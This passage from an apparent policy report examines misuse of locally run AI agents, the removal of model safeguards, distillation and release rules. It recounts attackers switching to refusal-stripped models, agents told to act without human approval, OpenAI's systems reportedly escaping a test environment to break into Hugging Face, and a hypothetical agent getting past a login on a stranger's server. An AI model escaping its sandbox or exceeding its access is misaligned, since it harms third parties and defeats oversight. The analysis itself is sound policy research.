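All of these measurements apply to the weights as published. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further and remove most of its refusals, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound. Users can also download models that others have already altered. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted some 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had deliberately altered to have no safeguards.

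Özcan and colleagues point out that well-meaning users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident when they adapt it, and that standard tests often miss the change. Someone who teaches a local agent to use a company's booking system is doing roughly what Hahm and colleagues did. Their partial remedy automatically adds a short opening phrase to the agent's responses to steer it towards refusing harmful tasks. On web tasks, it raised refusal rates by an average of 68.3% and lowered performance on ordinary work by 1.8%. It is useful to an employer who wants a safe agent, but a user who doesn't want it can leave it out.

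### Attempts at lasting safeguards

Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) developed a training method called TAR to make safeguards hard to remove. TAR repeatedly simulates an attacker who retrains the model to recover dangerous knowledge, then adjusts the original weights to make that attack less effective. A second term in the loss preserves the model's ordinary skills. They reported that the protection on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model survived hundreds of steps of hostile training.

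Within months, however, Qi and colleagues showed that small changes to the test, even a different random seed, could make the protection fail. By November 2025, Casper put the limit for the best methods of this type at a few dozen steps of hostile training, or "maybe a couple hundred at best", few enough for a determined person to run in an afternoon.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) left the dangerous knowledge out from the start. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, using a list of terms to flag documents that might help someone make a biological weapon and a classifier to decide which of those to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing required and had no noticeable effect on unrelated skills. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats.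 Casper, who worked on the study, describes this as about ten times the resistance of earlier methods.

Filtering training data has a weakness for agents, because a model can use information it never learned. Filtered models could use the missing material when O'Brien and colleagues put it in the prompt, and an agent with a search tool can fetch such material itself. The agent still has to find the right documents, which may not be public, and its searches may leave records with other companies. Filtering would help much less against cyberattacks, because the knowledge behind them overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, and a coding agent without that knowledge would be of little use. Later distillation could also undo the filtering if the teacher knows the removed material, so the developer would have to filter the teacher's answers as well.

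Before releasing the gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that its safeguards would fail and simulated a well-funded attacker by training gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It trained the model with a web browser for biology and as an agent on security puzzles for hacking. The resulting model still scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below its "High" threshold for both kinds of risk. It did slightly better in biology than other open models of the time, but not by enough to change OpenAI's decision to release the models.

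Because the model had tools, this test resembles a real local agent more closely than a test of the weights alone would. But it measured one model with the agent programs and training methods of mid-2025, and people can keep improving both for years and applying them to the same weights. The test also compared gpt-oss partly with what was already available. Each strong open release makes the next one look like a smaller step, so a series of models could pass this kind of comparison while the total risk keeps growing.

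## What is known about misuse of local agents

Most detailed accounts of people misusing AI agents come from providers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and each provider sees only its own service. If someone commits a crime with a local agent, no provider has a log of it. We should therefore expect few reports of local misuse, whether it is rare or common.

Suppose 1,000 criminals use closed models and another 1,000 use local ones. Providers detect and describe 10% of the first group, while investigators identify the model in 0.5% of the second group's crimes. The public hears of 100 cases with closed models and five with local ones, so it looks as if 95% of the criminals use closed models. Correcting that figure would require both detection rates, and nobody knows either rate.

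Reports probably undercount misuse of local models, because a victim can see what an agent did but not which model chose the actions. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes a May 2026 intrusion in which Clark's team at the security company Sysdig tracked an agent as it entered an internal database but never saw which model it used. That month, Google Threat Intelligence Group described an attack program that exploited a previously unknown flaw. The group was highly confident that an AI model had helped write the program, partly because the code contained an invented severity score. It did not believe the model was Gemini and did not name another.

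Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The company had large volumes of the attacker's commands to study, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that it did not know whether they came from a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI attributed the break-in to its own systems, which it said had escaped from a testing environment. If the agents had run on a private machine, Hugging Face might still not know what kind of model was responsible.

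### Cases with a local or self-hosted model

The strongest case became public in November 2026. *BOSSAI*, by the security company Acronis, describes a lone operator in Taiwan who used 12 AI agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. The operator broke into universities and emergency services providers and took medical and personal data.

The operator used commercial models to build the system, but those models refused every request to find or exploit a weakness. Chinese open models also refused, and responded with lectures about the law. The operator then switched to local models altered to remove their refusals. These complied, but they were less capable, ran short of computing power and made many mistakes. The operator had also told the agents not to ask questions, and they passed over a Honduran military base because they judged it out of scope.

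After being stopped by safeguards on other models, the operator carried on with models that had none, which is close to what critics of open weights fear. It is less clear how much the local models achieved, since the operator also used freely available platforms for automated security testing. Acronis could reconstruct this only because the operator's infrastructure was open to inspection. If the operator had secured it, investigators would have had little beyond the victims' logs.

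Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) describes an earlier case, a Russian propaganda network that set up more than 300 fake websites in 2025. Based on indirect evidence, the company thinks the network very likely writes its articles with self-hosted versions of Meta's Llama 3 that lack safeguards. A server linked to John Mark Dougan, the American in Moscow who very likely runs the sites, had a login page for a program often used with self-hosted models. A script that calls Ollama was visible on screen during a television interview with Dougan, and he has spoken of using an "uncensored" Llama. The *Washington Post* and the US Treasury say that Russian military intelligence pays for his servers.

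This is good evidence of misuse of local models, but not of local agents, because rewriting a news article takes one request and no tools. Recorded Future thinks the altered models made the network easier to spot because they followed instructions badly. One published article included the model's remark about its knowledge cutoff.

In a third group of cases, attackers ran agents on model servers that other people had left open to the internet. Clark's team watched one attack tool use an exposed Ollama server for about eight and a half hours in June 2026. Its targets were all on private practice networks, and Clark says its purpose is still unclear. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* reports an attempt against a real target, which the company's sensors blocked. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes a decoy server run by the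 security company Symantec. An attack agent connected to it with orders to work for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human for approval.

Researchers saw these agents because the attackers used somebody else's computer. An attacker with a suitable graphics card at home would never have touched the decoys. Surveys of open servers don't reveal such misuse either, since they can show only how people have set up their models. In the SentinelLABS scan, according to a news report on LexisNexis, researchers could read the standing instructions of roughly a quarter of the models. They judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity, but they could not tell whether anyone had been harmed.

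Criminals' advertising is no more reliable. Cato Networks (2025) examined a criminal service called Nytheon AI and found that it did run on several open-weight models. But Google Threat Intelligence Group found that Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as "self-hosted", ran on commercial services, including Gemini. Google then disabled the accounts and projects it had identified.

None of these cases shows that an offender benefited from skills copied from a closed model without permission. Clark's case comes closest. The tool requested seven models by name from the server, including an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 and a small Qwen3.5 model from the series that Alibaba allegedly trained with Claude's reasoning. But it also requested GPT-4o mini, which no Ollama server could supply, so the tool's developer doesn't seem to have chosen the models with much care.

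### PromptLock

In 2025 the security company ESET reported finding PromptLock, which it called the first AI-powered ransomware. The program used an open-weight model, run through Ollama, to write scripts that searched a victim's files and selected which to steal or encrypt. It looked like the first criminal use of a local model inside malware.

Two days later ESET learned that PromptLock came from a university, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. Md Raz, a doctoral candidate, and his colleagues had built it to study whether a language model could carry out a whole ransomware attack. According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, the confusion arose because the team had uploaded the prototype to VirusTotal, a site that scans suspicious files, without clearly marking where it came from. The program didn't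 work outside the laboratory. ESET had called it a proof of concept from the start, though people who read only the headline could easily have missed that.

The PromptLock file on VirusTotal shows that somebody wrote the program, but there was no victim or live attacker equipment to show that anybody used it. Later laboratory work, such as *Tiny Enough to Break In* (You, Adavelly and colleagues, 2026), suggests that a small local model can direct malicious software but is still too unreliable to do it well.

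In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were using malware that consults a model as it runs in active operations. The examples that You and colleagues list still depended on large hosted models or other outside services. PROMPTSPY, which Google analysed later, sends a description of the victim's phone screen to Gemini and receives instructions on where to tap, so Google could disable the assets behind it. Google is well placed to find programs that call Gemini but would struggle to find any that carry their own model.

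### The comparison with abusive images

Local misuse is much better documented for sexual images of children. Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed. The charity has observed that offenders prefer open image models because they can use them offline on their own devices, where moderation is rarely possible. So at least some offenders deliberately run models where no provider is monitoring them, and enough do so for the charity to notice.

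We can't infer from this that criminals will prefer local agents to the same degree. An open image model only has to produce a picture, while an agent has to get many steps right in a row, which is where small models are weakest. An offender can also make an image without contacting anyone, but an agent that commits fraud has to reach a victim through an email service, a shop or a bank.

Misuse of local agents is also harder to count than abusive images. An abusive image is illegal in itself and may circulate for years, so analysts can find and count such images without knowing who made them. But a fraudulent email from a local agent looks like any other fraudulent email. The lack of a comparable count for agents is therefore only weak evidence that such misuse is rare.

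### Marginal risk

Even a confirmed case leaves open how much the local model added. Kapoor and colleagues, whose five properties of open weights appeared at the start, argued in 2024 that critics should estimate an open model's marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the open model − expected harm without it

Some harm would occur even without the open model, because an offender could turn to a closed model, a search engine or existing hacking tools. Kapoor and colleagues ask analysts to name a specific threat, then assess how much of it already exists and how well current defences cope. Analysts then consider the evidence of added harm, how easy it is to defend against, and the assumptions behind the estimate. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on several kinds of misuse and found it insufficient to estimate the marginal risk.

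By this test, the Russian propaganda network gained little from self-hosting. Other propagandists write articles with closed models, and Google has seen Russian operators use Gemini this way. Self-hosting meant the network did not have to replace banned accounts, but it also made the text clumsier.

The Taiwanese operator probably gained more, since the commercial models had refused to attack anything. Yet Acronis doesn't know how those models would have responded to a forged letter authorising the work, and the spies whose campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 got Claude to break into real targets. The marginal risk of an open model therefore depends partly on how well closed models refuse. If OpenAI and Anthropic improve their safeguards, the same open model adds more risk than before.

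A fair estimate of the harm from open models would also subtract the harm they prevent. When Hugging Face tried to use closed models to analyse a break-in it had suffered, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the logs, and the stolen credentials in them, within its systems.

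### Why offenders still use monitored services

Providers keep catching people who misuse closed models, even though anyone worried about surveillance could download an open-weight model instead. Part of the reason is that closed models are better at long tasks. Removing an open-weight model's refusals may widen the gap. Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models* (2026) describes 82 simulated attacks on a cloud system. Qwen3.8-27B gained full control in 20.5% of its runs, and versions with the refusals removed did so in 2.3%. These percentages represent about eight successes and one, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but chance alone would seldom produce one this large. Tracebit sells defences against such attacks.

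Attackers also lose little when a provider catches them. Google found one China-linked group trying out a script that opens premium accounts and cancels them at once, and another using software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. If attackers can recover from a ban in a few minutes, they have little reason to buy a graphics card and use a weaker model. Others get computing power free by taking over somebody's server, which also hides their identity.

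Some criminals use both closed and local models. Cyberoo's *LLM attack workflows* describes a forum thread in which members discussed resold access to commercial models, local models without safeguards, and the cost of each useful output. They could send harmless-looking steps to a strong closed model and run the incriminating ones locally, much as the Taiwanese operator did after the refusals.

Offenders would have more reason to use local agents if small models became good enough for a particular crime, even without matching the best closed models. The same would be true if providers made new accounts harder to open, or if courts began to convict people using provider logs. Providers would then report less misuse, and they might take this for success when some of the offenders had only moved to machines that providers can't monitor.

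### Accidents

The break-in at Hugging Face was an accident rather than misuse in the usual sense, since nobody at OpenAI intended to steal from another company. It looked like an attack to Hugging Face, which described an "attacker" with agents. We know it was an accident because OpenAI was running the test and said so.

Accidents with local agents can be recorded as misuse, which makes the figures for misuse too high and the figures for accidents too low. Suppose a hobbyist's local agent can't open a file it needs, so it gets past a login on someone else's server to reach a copy. The server's owner finds signs of a break-in, but the hobbyist sees that the task is complete and may never check how the agent did it. If the incident is included in any statistics, it will probably be as a crime by an unknown person.

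Most people who run local agents presumably mean no harm, so accidents may well outnumber crimes, even if each does less damage. Local models may also add more to the risk of accidents than to the risk of crime, because a determined criminal without access to them can look for another tool, while an honest user who switches from a closed model may lose a monitor that would have stopped the agent in time. Nobody has measured how often that happens. Owners are the most likely to notice an accident, but they have no provider to report it to, and they could have to pay for the damage if they admit it to the victim.

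## Laws and government measures on distillation and the release of weights

When an agent runs locally, no provider keeps records that police or regulators could request, so most government action comes before people have the model. Governments have tried to stop developers from copying closed models and have set conditions for publishing weights. These measures can affect how soon a capability becomes available without monitoring, but very few would reveal more about what people do with a model once they have it.

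### American action against distillation

On 23 April 2026, the White House set out its position on distillation in a memorandum, NSTM-4, signed by its science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* summarises its four commitments: the government would tell American AI companies what it knows about distillers and their tactics, help the companies coordinate, develop good practice with them, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

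The memorandum imposes no penalties, and The Next Web noted that it came three weeks before a planned meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) wrote of its last commitment, "They're committing to exploring measures, but not actually taking them!" According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the State Department reportedly told its staff the day after the memorandum to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

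The advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September contains only voluntary recommendations. The most useful one for monitoring is that model providers, cloud platforms and services that combine many models should compare the activity they see. A campaign that splits its requests evenly among ten companies may look ordinary to each of them. But these companies are competitors, and a Just Security article reports that they share little because they are unsure what antitrust law allows. The author's organisation has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for a statement like the one they issued in 2014, in which they told companies that antitrust law shouldn't stop them from sharing cybersecurity information. With such a statement, providers could see more of how distillers collect outputs, but they still couldn't see what people do with the finished student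 models.

The US government has threatened penalties for distillation but has not imposed any. On 21 July, Fedasiuk recounts, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese labs that had built their models on "theft". The Commerce Department could also add labs to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply with certain goods and technology without a licence. In June, Uren writes, Reuters reported that the department was about to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek. The administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. By mid-October it had still not listed anyone over distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

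Putting a company on the Entity List restricts what Americans send to it, but anyone can still download what it publishes. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu (Z.AI), one of the accused companies, in January 2025 for other reasons. The listing may have slowed Zhipu by making chips harder to get, but Anthropic still counted 3.4 million exchanges by the company in the summer of 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that in September an American developer found Zhipu's newest open-weight model about as good at building complete cyberattacks as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

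Full blocking sanctions would go further, because they freeze a company's property and forbid transactions with it. According to Just Security, they would disrupt payments, hosting and licensing, and raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. They would have little effect on a person who already has the weights on a laptop, because running them involves no transaction with anyone.

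### The bill on model extraction

On 15 April, two members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced a more detailed plan, H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. As introduced, the bill centres on "model extraction attacks". It defines these as extracting the capabilities of a closed American model, without authorisation, to train or improve another model, when the person doing so gets around access controls, uses false credentials, or breaks terms that specifically prohibit training other models on the outputs.

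Any one of these conditions is enough, so the definition covers much more than fake accounts. If a university group in Germany opens an ordinary account in its own name, saves a few thousand agent runs and trains a small model on them against the provider's terms, that is an extraction attack under the third condition. The group also becomes an "entity of concern", the bill's term for any foreign person who conducts such an attack, wherever they live. An American start-up that does the same is not an entity of concern, because it isn't foreign.

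The definition also leaves gaps. It protects only closed models, so a developer who distils from an open-weight model is outside it, even if that model learned its skills from Claude. Just Security takes up a version of this problem, citing an analysis of how extracted skills spread from a few Chinese labs to others through open-weight releases, where penalties on particular companies can't easily reach. A developer who buys saved transcripts is a doubtful case, because the definition refers to "querying" and the buyer has sent no queries. The seller could still be liable as a "fraudulent account network provider", the bill's term for foreign businesses that knowingly supply accounts to get around regional limits. (The bill exempts services that merely help people in closed countries reach the internet, so an ordinary VPN company should be safe.)

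The government would have 180 days to identify who had carried out attacks. It could infer the purpose of the requests from their volume, timing and concentration on particular skills, much as Anthropic does. The State Department would publish the names, and a committee of agencies would vote on whether to put companies on the Entity List. In the introduced text, that vote concerns attacks made after the assessment is complete, so a company that stopped in time could avoid it. The president could also impose sanctions, including for earlier attacks, but wouldn't have to. Just Security defends this discretion because the option to withhold a penalty gives the government something to bargain with.

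Critics object to the reliance on terms of service. 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, points out that these are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time, so they make a poor basis for federal sanctions. The article recommends requiring both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, which would exempt the German university group. It also recommends that the government publish a summary of the evidence against each company it names. That would be an improvement, because outsiders now mostly have to take the word of the companies that were copied. Just Security hopes the assessment itself would help, since the public record doesn't yet show how much any particular lab depends on distillation.

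The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby, a site that tracks legislation. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May that implementing it would cost $35 million up to 2031. Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to pass the measure, on the grounds that it would give American developers more time to make their models safe.

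A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, is much milder. It would have NIST, the federal standards agency, write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026) notes in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on. Pat Harrigan, one of the sponsors, told Johnson that rivals can follow six to twelve months behind American companies while spending 5 to 10% as much. That implies a ten- to twentyfold saving, which is more than Ho thought likely across a broad set of skills. Harrigan's figure therefore looks too high, at least if he means distillation alone.

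| Measure | Latest known position | What it would let someone see |
|---|---|---|
| NSTM-4 | In effect since 23 April, without penalties | Distillers' tactics |
| Joint advisory | Published 8 September, voluntary | Campaigns spread over several providers |
| Treasury sanctions | Threatened on 21 July | Nothing new |
| Entity List | No listing over distillation by mid-October | Nothing new |
| H.R. 8283 | Through committee in April, still not law in mid-November | Names of alleged distillers |
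| AI Cyber Defense Act | Made public on 22 October | Possibly more distillation attempts, if companies follow the guidance |
| Procurement bans | In force for some public bodies | Models on those bodies' own systems |

### Procurement bans

Procurement bans stop public bodies from buying or using certain models, however those models were trained. Texas barred DeepSeek from state-owned devices in January 2025, and in December 2025 Congress passed a defence authorisation act requiring the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's models out of its systems.

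A ban on a model is harder to enforce than a ban on an app, because an app contacts its maker's servers and a network administrator can block the connection. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China spent seven months studying how American companies use Chinese models, drawing on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. In November they reported that these models are already used across the economy but that much of this use is hard to track. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product whose buyers never learn where the model came from.

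The committees compare this with Huawei's telephone equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later paid $5 billion to replace it. Radios on masts are easy to find, but to obey a ban on a model, an agency has to inventory the models inside everything it runs, including its suppliers' products. One heading in the committees' recommendations is "Know What Is Running". Such an inventory would restore some knowledge of local use, but it would cover only the agency's own machines and would list the models without recording what they do.

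The committees' first recommendation, "Build the American Alternative", could even reduce monitoring. The committees are concerned about Chinese influence over American companies, but if American developers respond with better and cheaper open-weight models, more people will run agents that no provider monitors.

### China's reply

China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the advisory on 9 September. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a spokesperson called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The spokesperson said China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies on this pretext, but did not specify them. In July the ministry had said that many American companies had distilled Chinese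 models.

Chen and Li, writing in the state-owned *Global Times*, complain with some justification that the advisory made its accusations without publishing evidence. However, the ministry's main argument doesn't address the whole charge. The American agencies also call distillation legitimate and useful, but they object to the scale and the deception. In Chen and Li's account, the spokesperson didn't mention the fake accounts. An earlier commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai interpreted NSTM-4 as a sign of American unease about China's open-source models.

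The threat matters for the choice of measures because the dispute is part of the wider relationship between the United States and China. Uren thinks penalties on named companies would deter better than any other available measure, but that Washington would have to risk its trade relations with China to impose them. The cancelled listings in June support his view.

### Whom to punish, and for what

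Fedasiuk would punish fraud but not distillation itself. He argues that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data. If it did work, it would protect two or three leading labs and hurt everyone else who wants to build on their advances. By his test, a company that runs 25,000 fake accounts deserves sanctions but the German university group doesn't, so H.R. 8283 in its original form goes further than he would. His approach would leave a gap in monitoring, since a patient developer with a few genuine accounts could still copy a narrow skill into a small agent and publish it.

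Uren doubts that the US government can do much about distillation, because distillers are only some of the customers of the Chinese market in resold access. Students, professors, programmers and hobbyists also buy there, at 70 to 90% below the official price. The sellers forge identity papers, and when a provider requires a live check, they send recruiters to poor countries to find real people to pass it. He expects this market to adapt to any measure short of an outright ban on access. The export controls that the US government used to close off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June probably did stop distillation of both models, but only because nobody else could use them either.

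Some later evidence suggests he was too gloomy, more about companies than about governments. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report of 26 November carried by The Business Times, cites people familiar with Z.AI who say its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, has missed its planned November release. One of them attributes the delay partly to American companies' better safeguards against distillation. This is the first sign of the slowdown one would expect if the accused companies had relied on hidden reasoning, but it comes from anonymous sources, and large training runs fall behind for many other reasons. Z.AI did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, the same week.

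The same report describes a government measure that may have more effect than any of those in the table. Since 19 November, a Commerce Department rule has required licences with the aim of limiting Chinese companies' access to large numbers of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses this computing power entirely. After NSTM-4 came out, IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* had argued that distillation policy also needed to address access to chips. A developer needs chips to turn another company's outputs into a large model, and chips are much harder to smuggle than text. The rule would barely affect someone who trains a 9-billion-parameter student for a few hundred dollars.

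Others want fewer restrictions. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, favours allowing American developers to use distillation. This would address the complaint that Chinese companies benefit from outputs that American start-ups are not allowed to use, but it would also produce more models that nobody monitors.

The widest disagreement in Washington is over the Chinese models themselves. Fedasiuk describes one camp that wants to restrict them or ban them from American infrastructure, and another, mostly programmers and technologists who use them, that wants the government to leave the models alone. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that beat American ones on price. The investor Bill Gurley wrote that treating open models as a danger that requires licensing goes against free-market principles. Chen and Li report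 that nearly 200 American start-ups asked the government not to cut off their access.

A ban would mainly increase monitoring of users who obey the law. A bank or a hospital would move its agents to other models, some of them on services that keep logs, while a criminal would keep the downloaded weights. Worries about hidden behaviour in Chinese models or dependence on Chinese companies might still justify the ban, but those problems are separate from the loss of provider monitoring.

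### Rules on release in Europe and the United States

None of the main laws on advanced models forbids developers from publishing weights. The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating the decision. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 and are heaviest for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models have to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Models released under an open licence are exempt from some of the paperwork unless they have systemic risk.

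The duty to report incidents could in theory supply some of the missing statistics on accidents and misuse, but a developer that has published its weights has to wait for a victim, a journalist or the police to tell it about an incident.

The Act does more to reveal a model's origin. Developers of general-purpose models, including openly licensed ones, must publish a summary of their training data. In its template for this summary, the European Commission asks whether the developer trained on text from other AI models, for example through distillation, and which models these were. Truthful answers would settle many disputes about who distilled which model, but a company that had used thousands of fake accounts to distill a model would have a strong reason not to name it.

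California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and applies most of its duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies have to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents. The office also has to accept reports from the public, so a person who discovers that a local agent has done something terrible can report it there. However, the law covers only extreme events, such as deaths or a billion dollars of damage, so it wouldn't apply if Ines's agent deleted her mailbox.

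New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the basis of amendments that brought it close to California's law. That law has no distillation clause, so the amendments probably removed New York's. As signed, the act was due to take effect in January 2027.

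The clause would have applied to a company that spent tens of millions of dollars copying a leading model, but not to Lù and Reddy's web agent, which cost a few hundred dollars in chip rental to train.

### Why compute thresholds miss small students

Lawmakers use computing power as a threshold because developers can estimate it before training ends and it roughly correlates with capability in models trained from scratch. Distillation weakens that correlation, as the web agent case shows.

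The usual estimate for the computing power used in training is

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the model uses every parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The agent has 9 billion parameters and learned from 16,353 examples, each of them twice. If the training cut off each example at 8,000 tokens, it read at most about 2.6 × 10⁸ tokens, so

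6 × (9 × 10⁹) × (2.6 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations

This is roughly 700,000 times below the European threshold and 7 million times below the Californian one.

The hardware limits how much computation the training could have used, regardless of the length of the examples. The training took up to 16 hours on eight chips. If each chip can do at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, together they did at most 4.6 × 10²⁰, which is still less than 1/20,000 of the European rule's threshold.

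The European rules count more than the last stage of training. The Act's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, include synthetic data generation along with fine-tuning and the main stage of training, so the computation Gemini used to produce the examples should count too. Google doesn't publish Gemini's size, but if it uses a trillion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter, writing the 7.8 million tokens that the student imitated would take 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, about as many as training the student. Reading a 10,000-token page at each of the 16,353 steps would take another 3.3 × 10²⁰. The total is still nearly 30,000 times below the threshold, and it would stay far below even if Lù and Reddy had discarded ten runs for every one they kept. The recitals don't mention the vast computation that went into training Gemini itself, which is where the student's new skills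 came from.

Counting the base model's training adds more compute, but not enough to reach the European threshold for systemic risk. Alibaba reported using about 36 trillion tokens to train its earlier Qwen3 series. If it used the same number for Qwen3.5-9B, the main stage of training took about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Alibaba would then have the ordinary duties for a general-purpose model but not those for systemic risk.

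Lù and Reddy wouldn't take on even a provider's ordinary duties by modifying the model. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes responsible as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training's computing power. A third of 1.9 × 10²⁴ is about 6.5 × 10²³, some 46,000 times what the fine-tuning needed. The rule sensibly spares small businesses that adapt a model to their own documents, but it doesn't measure how much the model changed. The web agent became much better at basic tasks in unfamiliar software with a tiny fraction of the original computing power, and such training can also weaken a model's refusals.

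To cover this agent, lawmakers would have to lower the threshold to about 10¹⁹ operations. A single chip that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second can complete the agent's training in 39 hours. The law would then apply to a student's weekend project and to many thousands of others, too many for any regulator to review their paperwork.

Lawmakers could instead count the teacher's computing power toward the student's. New York's original clause did something like this, but only for students above a minimum cost. Without that minimum, the rule would treat a model trained on a few hundred of Claude's answers the same as one trained on millions, and almost any new model has learned from some AI-written text because the web now contains so much of it. A regulator would also have to know which teacher a developer used, and developers who broke a provider's terms have a strong reason to hide it.

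The more promising approach is to regulate models by what they can do. The AI Act lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold, based partly on its results on capability tests. The Commission may also consider how many registered users a model has, but this doesn't help with a model that people download without registering. Someone has to test the models first, and while CAISI and AISI have tested a handful of the largest, nobody tests the thousands of small variants in the same way.

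### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues propose that a risk assessment and demonstrated safety should determine how openly a developer releases a model. Under such a scheme, a new model might go first to outside testers, then to the public through an API, then as weights to vetted researchers and companies, and finally as weights to everyone. A model that failed a test would stay at its current stage of release.

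Unlike the other rules on release, this one would produce evidence about how people use the model. While the model is available only through an API, its developer can watch what people try to do with it, count the accidents and fix what it can before releasing the weights, which it can't take back. The evidence would be incomplete, because people who want to avoid monitoring can wait for the weights, and because nobody using the API can retrain the model to remove its refusals. Releasing the weights with this evidence would still be better than releasing them with no record of use.

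Distillers could also use the API stage, while the model was still under observation, to save its outputs and publish a student model trained on them before the developer had decided whether the original was safe to release. Holding a model back delays the spread of its skills only until someone else publishes a similar one. According to the House committees, that took about five months for Mythos Preview's ability to build attacks, and no American rule on release could apply to the company that published the rival model.

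A tiered system would therefore need Chinese developers to take part, and the main pressure on them to release less is commercial. The House committees report that new licences for some Chinese models require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If it restricts access, the supply of new open weights could shrink even without a safety law, but copies already downloaded would keep working.

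## Controls by hosts, compute suppliers and the services agents act on

After people download a model's weights, other companies often still handle part of an agent's work. A host may run the model, a cloud company may own the chips, and a shop or bank receives whatever the agent sends. Several proposals would have these companies do some of the monitoring that the original provider can't.

| Control | Developer's service | Host's servers | User's own machine |
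|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks and screening by whoever runs the model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gated downloads and removals | Not relevant | Before the host copies the weights | Before the user downloads them |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Not needed | If the host rents its chips | No |
| Searching model logs for planted text | Yes | If the host keeps logs | No |
| Signed web traffic | If the operator signs | If the operator signs | If the user signs |
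| Login, payment and DNA order checks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Employer logging | On work accounts | On work accounts | On work devices |

### Hosts

A host receives every prompt, so it could do most of what Anthropic and OpenAI do for their own models. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with GitHub, lists usage monitoring among the things such companies can do. Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism goes further in CTC Sentinel (2026) and wants hosts to investigate customers who run models on a large scale with the refusals removed. A host is well placed to do this because it knows which weights it is running and who pays for them.

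The terms of leading hosts require much less. Together AI, which runs many open-weight models, forbids uses that encourage crime. Its May 2026 terms allow it to monitor customers and suspend them to prevent a credible risk of harm, but don't commit it to monitoring anyone. Any customer can switch on zero data retention in the settings, whereas OpenAI has to approve customers for it.

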